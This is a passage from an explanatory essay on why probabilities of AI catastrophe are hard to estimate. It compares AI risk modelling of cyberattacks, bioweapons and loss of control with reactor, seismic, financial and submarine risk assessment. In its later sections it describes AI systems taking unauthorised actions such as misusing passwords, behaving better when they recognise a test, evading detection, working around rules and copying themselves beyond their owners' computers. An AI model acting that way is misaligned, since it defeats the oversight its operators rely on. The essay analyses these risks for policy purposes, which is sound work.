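Multiplying the averages would make the attack with AI look almost three times less likely than it is, because a criminal who gets past the first step has probably found a weak company and will find the other steps easier too. Reactor analysts make the same error when they overlook common-cause failures. Multiplying the averages can also make an attack look more likely than it is, for example if breaking in tends to alert the company's staff and so makes the later steps harder.

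As with reactor designs, the comparison suffers less than the totals. The estimated increase from AI is 2.2 times instead of 2.5.

SaferAI's method can avoid the mistake in principle, because it asks experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. In the example, the right answers with AI would be 39%, 61% and 67%, which multiply to 15.8%. But an expert would have to work out how much to infer about the company from each success, and people who think about each step separately will tend to answer 39% three times.

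### A network for setting thresholds

AI companies mostly define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several that depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the increase in an attacker's success or reach from using AI. One exception is the threshold set by the AI company Magic, which includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws, though this measures capability rather than how often people will be harmed.

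Jackson and colleagues propose to replace such thresholds with probabilities from a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows connecting uncertain quantities that affect one another. When an analyst enters new evidence about one quantity, the computer updates the others by Bayes' rule. SaferAI also stores its attack chains in such networks. Jackson's group wants to use them to decide when a model has crossed a limit, and to include defences as well as attacks.

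Suppose analysts give a new model a 20% chance of being able to write expert-quality malicious code. Attacks succeed 10% of the time if it can and 4% if it can't, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 5.2%. The model then passes a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and other models 30%. This raises the chance that it is capable to 43% and the chance of a successful attack to 6.6%. If a regulator had limited the chance of a successful attack to 6%, the model would now be over the limit.

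The answer depends on how often a model without the skill would pass. If that rate were 60% instead of 30%, the chance of a successful attack would fall to 5.6%, and the model would stay under the limit. The network makes this dependence easy to see, but somebody still has to measure the pass rate.

When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of observations. For instance, an expert who says 10% might count as two successes in 20 attempts. If researchers later observe ten successes in 80 real attempts, the combined estimate is 12 in 100. The expert's opinion matters less as evidence accumulates. The choice of 20 attempts is a judgement about how far to trust the expert.

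Networks also become unmanageable as they grow. A quantity that depends on ten others, each of which can be true or false, needs 1,024 separate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small networks for narrow questions. They do not propose their own threshold for intolerable risk, which they say is for society to decide and is not a statistical question.

### Problems that the modellers have not solved

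In September 2026, people behind both approaches published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which describes what still doesn't work. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray was one of the lead authors, so much of the criticism comes from people who want the methods to succeed.

The first problem is that nobody can list all the ways AI might cause harm. Even in cybersecurity, where catalogues of attacks exist, risk models cover only part of the field. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that a system is safe, which a regulator usually needs to know before allowing its release.

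A second problem is correlation between the inputs. A model with five uncertain inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

Whether the uncertainties are independent matters most for the worst outcomes. Suppose an attack has three steps, and AI is equally likely to leave each step's chance of success unchanged or to multiply it by 1.6. If the three uncertainties are independent, there is a one in eight chance that all three steps become easier, which would make the attack about four times as likely to succeed. If one underlying ability determines all three, that chance is one in two. The average multiplier changes much less, from 2.2 to 2.5, so a report that gave only the average would hide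 most of the difference in the chance of the worst outcome.

Qualified experts are also scarce, because useful estimates require knowledge of both AI and the field of harm. The workshop's participants thought that good general forecasters might partly make up for the shortage, but doubted whether they could judge highly technical steps. Simulated experts are cheap and plentiful, but relying on them means using AI to estimate the danger from AI, and a blind spot in the language model could affect every scenario.

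The hardest problem is checking the results. The catastrophes the risk models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Analysts can test whether small changes in the inputs reverse a risk model's conclusions, but a model can pass that test and still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps in the model instead. For example, researchers can run a controlled trial in which only one of two groups of novice hackers has access to an AI model, then compare both groups' success with what the risk model predicted.

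Such trials may soon be the only way to measure how much AI helps attackers. As more attackers use AI, often without leaving any sign of it, analysts will find it harder to observe what attackers can do without it. The baseline in SaferAI's third step will then depend on old records, from when defences were different.

The workshop's participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Even if the models gave different estimates of total damage, the same precaution might reduce the damage most in all of them. However, the models could share an error, as climate models can.

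### What the European code requires

Some companies have to attempt risk modelling anyway. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and an accompanying Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for signatories to both model and estimate systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

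The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. A company could probably justify either a report card with tenfold bands or a full simulation, and the two might not be comparable. California's SB 53 is more specific about harm, requiring the largest developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It sets a threshold for the size of the catastrophe but not for its probability.

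### Whether tests now supply failure rates

Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries. AI researchers have recently begun to collect similar-looking data. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the share of test runs in which models took actions nobody had authorised. These rates come from observed AI behaviour and don't depend on experts guessing what a benchmark score means.

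AI testers choose situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, since they would learn little from thousands of uneventful runs. The failure rates they measure are therefore not yet failure rates for ordinary use. To convert a test rate into a deployment rate, an analyst must also know how often such situations arise outside the laboratory.

Suppose a model misuses a password it finds in 10% of test runs, and one real task in 50,000 gives it a similar opportunity. It would then misuse a password in one task in 500,000, or about 20 times a day if customers gave it ten million tasks a day. Applying the 10% to all tasks would wrongly predict a million misuses a day. If the opportunity arose in one task in 500, there would be about 2,000 a day. The test has measured the 10% well, but most of the uncertainty is about how often the opportunity arises.

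Other differences could make the real rate higher or lower than the measured one. Testers sometimes turn off safeguards that customers would have, which makes bad behaviour more common in tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Running one scenario many times can make the percentage look precise, but it provides little evidence about other scenarios. A rate measured for one model also may not hold for its successor.

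The probability that an unsanctioned action leads to serious harm needs its own estimate. Most misuses of a password would do little damage, just as most reactor faults do not melt the fuel. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks better evidence that a capability exists than of how likely anyone is to use it. Test counts are already useful for comparing two models in the same situation. To estimate a real-world rate, companies would also have to count incidents in normal use and the tasks in which nothing went wrong.

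### Misuse and loss of control

Nearly all the numbers so far concern misuse, mostly cyberattacks. Criminals have attacked computers for decades, so analysts know the usual steps and have a patchy record of attempts and losses.

Biological weapons are also a form of misuse, but there is much less evidence about them. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply SaferAI's method to both cyberattacks and biological attacks. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, using many values they had chosen themselves, but concluded that the evidence on biological attacks could not support a number. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years does at least set an upper limit on their rate. Attackers had little help from AI in those years, so the limit may not hold for long.

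John Halstead and Luca Righetti answered a narrower question, in work that Murray and colleagues describe. They estimated how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic if AI enabled an extra ten percentage points of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A government can use this estimate to decide what to watch for, but the total risk also depends on whether AI gives that much help.

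Analysts have not agreed on even the outline of a calculation for loss of control. SaferAI's equation begins with the number of attackers and how often they try. When an AI system pursues a harmful goal of its own, there may be no attacker to count. Analysts might instead count the hours that capable systems work without supervision, then estimate how often one would act against its operators, avoid detection, and keep control of enough resources to do lasting damage. Tests can provide some evidence about the first of these steps and perhaps the second. Nobody has seen the whole sequence happen, and loss of control has no counterpart to the MITRE catalogue, so different groups have no shared list of steps to measure.

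Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control eventually, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues considered AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely. They avoided estimating expected harm by basing their proposed threshold on how fast AI is improving. A regulator could use such a threshold as a warning sign, but it gives no probability of catastrophe.

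Touzet and colleagues think a probability may not be enough for the most severe outcomes. They want developers to guarantee that certain things can't happen, as engineers in other dangerous industries must for some kinds of accident. Developers can't yet give strong guarantees for today's models because they don't understand well enough how the models work.

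## What separates these fields from machine learning?

Analysts who compare AI with older hazards usually start with technical differences. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) names two advantages that most established fields of risk assessment have over AI. Analysts in those fields generally know which harmful events to look for, and they have working models of how often those events happen and how severe they are. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it leads to.

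Another explanation is that regulators demanded numbers from the older fields, and paid for them, because they had to decide whether to license a reactor or bury waste under a mountain. Until recently, nobody with that kind of power asked machine learning researchers for a probability of catastrophe. The older fields' numbers may also be worse than they look, and machine learning researchers may be right not to imitate them.

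The table lists six conditions that should make a probability easier to estimate or more likely to appear. The grades are judgements, and a reasonable analyst could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| | Measured parts | Scaling law | Stable process | Closed list of failure paths | No intelligent adversary | Decision that requires a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes, except for sabotage | Yes |
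| Earthquakes | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Eruptions | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Climate sensitivity | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Nuclear war | Partly | No | No | No | No | No, though officials want one |
| AI misuse | Partly, for cyberattacks | No | No | Partly, for cyberattacks | No | Only recently, and loosely |
| AI loss of control | First steps only | No | No | No | Uncertain | Only recently, and loosely |

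Climate science has a "yes" for measured parts because scientists can study water vapour, snow and clouds separately, although these are feedbacks, not components that fail. The climate row also leaves out emissions, which depend on people's choices.

No row has a full "yes" for a closed list. Rasmussen's team left out operators who misread their instruments, and the forecasters for Tohoku left out an earthquake that broke several fault segments at once. Carpenter and colleagues are therefore a little generous to the older fields, whose analysts have often been surprised by how a disaster happened. An incomplete list can't by itself explain why AI has so few published estimates, because reactor analysts and seismologists published estimates without complete lists.

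### What makes AI technically different

Reactor analysts could partly make up for an incomplete list with failure rates for pumps and valves, and seismologists could infer the rate of large earthquakes from small ones. AI analysts can do neither. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may find and exploit weaknesses its designers never knew about, for example by finding an unexpected way to satisfy the goal they set. Engineers often describe a machine by its average time between failures, but that average means little if the machine can learn new ways to fail or its makers keep changing it.

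A reactor also does one job in one place, so engineers can write a short list of severe accidents that it must withstand. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such a list for a general-purpose model, which people can use in many fields. Its developers also have no blueprint of its internal logic, because they trained it on data instead of designing each part.

Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that the system be purely physical is too strict, since reactor analysts also estimate human error. It matters more whether people change their behaviour in response to the analyst's estimate or to the defences built on it. A tired operator's mistakes don't depend on how likely the analyst thought they were, but a hacker may choose a way in because the defenders left it unguarded.

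Touzet and colleagues give phishing as an example. Suppose an attacker has sent 100 fraudulent emails to a company and all have failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 3%. A hundred tests of a valve without a malfunction would be good evidence of its reliability because a valve doesn't learn, but the attacker may have learned enough from the failed emails to make the next one work.

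The fields in the first four rows of the table differ from those in the last three mainly because they study a fairly stable process and face no adversary. These two features nearly always occur together, so seven cases can't show which matters more. Finance is a useful extra case because banks calculate probabilities of loss every day, even though markets change quickly and traders respond to one another.

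A common measure is value at risk. If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $1 million at the 95% level, its owner expects to lose more than that on one day in 20. In a year of 250 trading days this should happen 12 or 13 times, so a bank can find out fairly soon if its model is badly wrong. The measure doesn't capture how large the losses will be on those days. To prepare for a severe crisis, regulators also run stress tests, in which they specify a deep recession or a market crash, without needing to know its probability, and ask whether the bank would survive.

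Finance therefore suggests that analysts can estimate probabilities despite an unstable process and clever opponents when they see frequent losses and can keep correcting their models. This is harder when the event is also rare, because the process may change before anyone has collected enough evidence. That problem applies more to nuclear war and AI catastrophes than to ordinary online fraud.

### What institutions can and can't supply

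Carpenter and colleagues also argue that harms often become countable only after people build the institutions to count them, which is the best reason not to treat the technical conditions as fixed. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let researchers combine cases of liver damage from many hospitals. Before that, doctors could see that a patient was ill but could not use the case to help calculate a rate.

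Similar work made reactor estimates possible. General Electric's statisticians gave up on them in the 1950s partly because the company had not kept its failure data in a usable form, and Rasmussen later borrowed records from other industries. In cybersecurity, Touzet and colleagues cite a review that found a serious lack of data on rare, costly attacks. Secrecy contributes to these gaps as much as the technology does, since many companies don't disclose breaches and attackers don't report their failed attempts. The "partly" entry for AI misuse under measured parts could improve if a regulator made companies report incidents in a common format.

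Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that national regulators often require risk modelling and international bodies often set standards for it. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization published its first manual on safety management in 2006, and a binding international standard followed in 2013. By then, airlines and manufacturers had decades of incidents to put into the new system.

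AI developers have only recently faced comparable demands. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI safety, and 16 developers signed a set of commitments. Jackson and colleagues note that these commitments, like the European and Californian rules, leave most of the method undefined. By contrast, a reactor owner who asks to change a licence knows which frequency to calculate and what limits apply.

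But even a powerful client that asks for a number may not get one, or may get one without the evidence that would make it reliable. The committee that studied nuclear war for Congress gave no overall probability, although no licence depended on its answer. The Department of Homeland Security produced numbers for bioterrorism, but its reviewers advised the government not to rely on the model as it stood.

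Clients can also ask how much a catastrophe would cost without asking how likely it is, which is easier to answer. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires American insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the time of day, the wind and the boundaries of the contaminated area. Insurers mainly have to estimate the cost of damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, not the likelihood of the attack. An insurer can work out the cost from its own policies, but it has no comparable source of information about terrorists' intentions.

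Governments have sometimes acted on catastrophic risks without estimating their probability. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose supporters considered some risks intolerable and wanted a ban instead of a calculated limit. Regulation therefore doesn't always produce numbers, but it tends to when officials must decide how much of a risk to permit and somebody has already collected the data.

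### What machine learning accepts as evidence

The claim that machine learning had no client demanding numbers is also only half true. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the field's present habits to pressure from its funders. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers mostly judged one another's work, as scientists in other fields do. They split into rival camps, promised more than they delivered and lost much of their funding. American government funders then steered the field toward tasks of military and commercial interest on which progress was measurable.

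*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how machine learning came to use benchmarks, which are shared tests with public rankings. In 1966, two leading AI researchers gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. Twenty years later, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, still had to judge whether such promises were coming true. It adopted a format in which everyone worked on the same narrow task with the same public data, and the organizers scored each program on examples its makers had not seen.

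This is close to what one would expect from Porter's account of distrustful outsiders. Machine learning researchers faced pressure to quantify and did so with great success, but their client wanted to know how well a program performed, not how much harm it might do.

The scores then became the field's main standard of evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka quote a description of benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, because a new method usually has to beat the best existing score. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks the only mechanism that moderates the community's scientific activity. Many researchers would explain this reliance by saying that without benchmarks they would be left with "rhetorical argument and incomparable anecdotes", as *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) puts it. *Position*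 (2026), which criticizes these habits, identifies formal guarantees, usually proved for idealized settings, as the other accepted kind of support.

A machine learning researcher trained to distrust anecdotes may see an expert panel's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe as one more anecdote, even if the panel followed a careful procedure, because the estimate is neither a benchmark score nor a proof. This is an inference from how the field judges new methods, not a measurement of how its reviewers treat expert panels. Many of the same researchers give probabilities when surveyed, so this distrust seems to affect what they consider publishable evidence more than what they are willing to guess.

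Career incentives probably reinforce this difference. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's argument that if only record scores lead to prestigious publications, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. A researcher who spends two years collecting incident rates for a risk model has no such score to report.

Benchmark scores can't easily be turned into estimates of catastrophic risk. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score can be treated as an estimate of future performance if the developers didn't use the test examples to build the model, the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, and there are enough of them. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions without one dangerous mistake. By the rule of three, its rate of dangerous mistakes on similar questions is probably below three in 10,000. If customers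 ask ten million such questions a day, there could still be nearly 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The limit also doesn't apply to questions unlike those in the test, which criminals might ask.

The scores are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. According to *Position*, the choice of test set can decide which model comes first, and random variation between training runs can exceed the reported improvement. Machine learning researchers are used to this uncertainty, which is easy to understate, and they know how to argue about it, but they don't yet know how to argue about a probability of catastrophe.

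These fields may be closer to machine learning than they look. Cooke's classical model is much like a benchmark for human experts. Machine learning researchers could use it to judge a panel on AI risk, for instance by asking the panel to predict the results of forthcoming trials with novice hackers. However, skill on such questions might not carry over to predicting a rare catastrophe.

The technical and institutional explanations also reinforce each other. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* attributes the dominance of benchmarks partly to the opacity of deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks. Researchers found it hard to judge these models by examining how they worked, so they relied more on benchmark scores. This favored large, opaque models because they were the most accurate. If this history is right, funders and reviewers helped make the field's models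 opaque through what they chose to reward. Had they rewarded models people could inspect, the field might now have more parts to measure.

### Whether the older numbers deserve imitation

Someone who accepts Downer's view that reactor estimates can't be trusted may think machine learning is better off without such estimates. The best support for this comes from SUBSAFE, a US Navy engineering programme that has far better evidence than AI has. Touzet and colleagues describe how the Navy uses it to make sure that its submarines' hulls stay watertight and that a boat can recover from flooding. The Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or testing. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for this purpose, because nobody can verify them.

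A submarine's parts have been measured and its physics is well understood, and the Navy must decide whether each boat is fit to dive. From the technical and institutional explanations, we would expect Navy engineers to certify each boat with a probability. They refuse to, which shows that a competent field can meet most of the conditions in the table and still prefer other evidence.

But the Navy requires evidence in place of a number. If the records for a weld or a batch of steel are missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the work may have been. Touzet and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently verify an AI system's safety to the standard of traditional engineering, so AI developers have no comparable proof to offer. The Navy's rule, applied to AI, would keep a system out of service until its developer had the evidence, so it doesn't justify declining to estimate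 the risk and releasing the system anyway.

Submarine engineers also use probabilities where they have no such evidence. For a new hazard, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, they estimate how likely different fires are and use the estimates to improve the design. They don't treat the estimates as proof that the technology is safe.

The older fields' record isn't a reason to withhold estimates either. Rasmussen's estimate of the meltdown rate now looks only a few times too low, and NASA's working engineers came close to the shuttle's final loss rate. NASA's managers, who had no method for their figure, were wrong by a factor of about 1,500. In these few cases, the people who had studied how things fail came much closer than those who had not. This is a reason to distrust numbers produced without a method, but it also suggests that better methods can make estimates more accurate.

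Bias is a more serious worry. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that giving a high estimate can be a way to show commitment to AI safety. Election forecasters with a similar bias would discover it after a few elections, but extinction forecasters have no such results to check their estimates against.

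Reactor experts had the opposite incentive, since their sponsors wanted reassurance, yet Rasmussen's fault trees produced an unwelcome result. Unlike a single percentage from a survey, a detailed calculation has steps that critics can check, so it can sometimes correct a bias before a catastrophe exposes it.

Machine learning researchers do not seem to be withholding numbers out of distrust, since nearly all of those who answer surveys give one. The weakness of the older fields' numbers is a reasonable argument for caution in official documents, but it is a poor explanation of why machine learning developed differently. That had more to do with what the field's funders wanted to measure.

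### What prevents an estimate and what only widens it

Anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by stating a degree of belief. It is harder to determine when evidence can limit that estimate to a range a sceptic would have to accept.

Many of AI's disadvantages only widen the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a good reference class is a matter of degree. They cite Philip Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro. This had never happened, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Each comparison would give a different rate, and a cautious forecaster could report the full range. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is so much less familiar that the range would be useless for policy.

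A changing process also widens the range at first. Suppose researchers find that 4% of attacks of a certain kind succeed, and they know only that the rate could at most halve or double each year. After two years, it could be anywhere from 1% to 16%. After five years, the lower limit is about 0.1%, and the old measurement no longer provides an upper limit below 100%. How often researchers can repeat the measurement therefore matters as much as how accurate it was.

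Leaving out failure paths also makes the total too low, however precisely analysts measure the rest. Rasmussen's team had an independent upper limit from the reactors' operating record, but AI has no comparable limit. Even ten years without a catastrophe would only rule out rates above about 0.3 per year, and most of those years would involve much weaker systems. Counting each company that uses AI as separate experience, as analysts do with each reactor, would add less evidence than it seems to, because many companies use copies of the same model.

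Carpenter and colleagues go further and argue that probability loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the possible events. This seems too strong, because an analyst can define a catastrophe by its result, such as a million deaths, and put all the unimagined causes into one category. Seismologists do something similar when they allow for earthquakes on undiscovered faults. They can estimate a rate for these earthquakes because undiscovered faults also produce small earthquakes, which instruments record.

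AI incidents could play part of that role. A rule from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If companies reported 200 incidents and 12 types had occurred only once, the chance that the next incident would be of a new type would be about 6%. Provided the process producing incidents had not changed much, this would show how incomplete the list of ordinary failures was, but not how many of the unseen types could be catastrophic.

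Carpenter and colleagues propose to lengthen the list. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, like the terrorism exercise's account of the Atlanta bomb, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The sponsor would publish the results and commission another round. Keeping the teams apart should stop the writers from favouring stories that are easy to price. The underwriters would still need a basis for their probabilities, whereas insurers in the terrorism exercise mostly don't have to supply any.

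### Why loss of control is harder than misuse

Analysts of misuse can start from a baseline without AI, and cyber insurers already want risks expressed in money. A widely used framework, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, breaks cyber risk into how often attacks happen, how vulnerable the target is and how much an attack costs. A computer then simulates many possible years. Touzet and colleagues warn that users often assume these factors are independent and extreme losses are rare, which can understate losses in the worst years. Insurers can still find some of their errors because they see claims every month.

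For everyday cyberattacks, adversaries and changing technology mostly widen the range of estimates. The risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is harder to estimate, because such an attack may depend on several systems failing together in a way that doesn't show up in ordinary insurance claims. The risk of a biological attack is harder still, and analysts may be able to estimate only how much a certain kind of help from AI would raise it.

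Loss of control lacks even a baseline. Touzet and colleagues point out that nobody can test it directly, and that researchers have trouble identifying which observable behaviour would show that it was becoming more likely. The table's entry for an adversary is "uncertain" because an analyst may not know whether the next model will only make mistakes, which can be treated somewhat like operator errors, or will work around the rules people give it, which is more like what a hacker does. In the second case, an estimate based on the system's past mistakes could be far too low.

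This prevents a well-supported estimate of the total at present, but analysts may still be able to set an upper limit. A chain of events can't be more probable than its least probable necessary step. Suppose every route to a permanent loss of control required an AI system to copy itself to computers that its owners did not control, and good evidence showed that the chance of this was below one in 10,000 per year. The chance of the whole catastrophe would then be below one in 10,000 per year, even if nobody could estimate the later steps. Analysts would not need a complete list of routes, just as a reactor analyst doesn't need to list every path to a meltdown to know that each one requires the fuel to lose its cooling.

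The limit would hold only if every route passed through that step. An AI system that gained influence by persuading its owners, for example, might never need to leave their computers. Researchers would also need evidence that a model behaved the same way outside their tests, and they would have to collect new evidence whenever the model changed.
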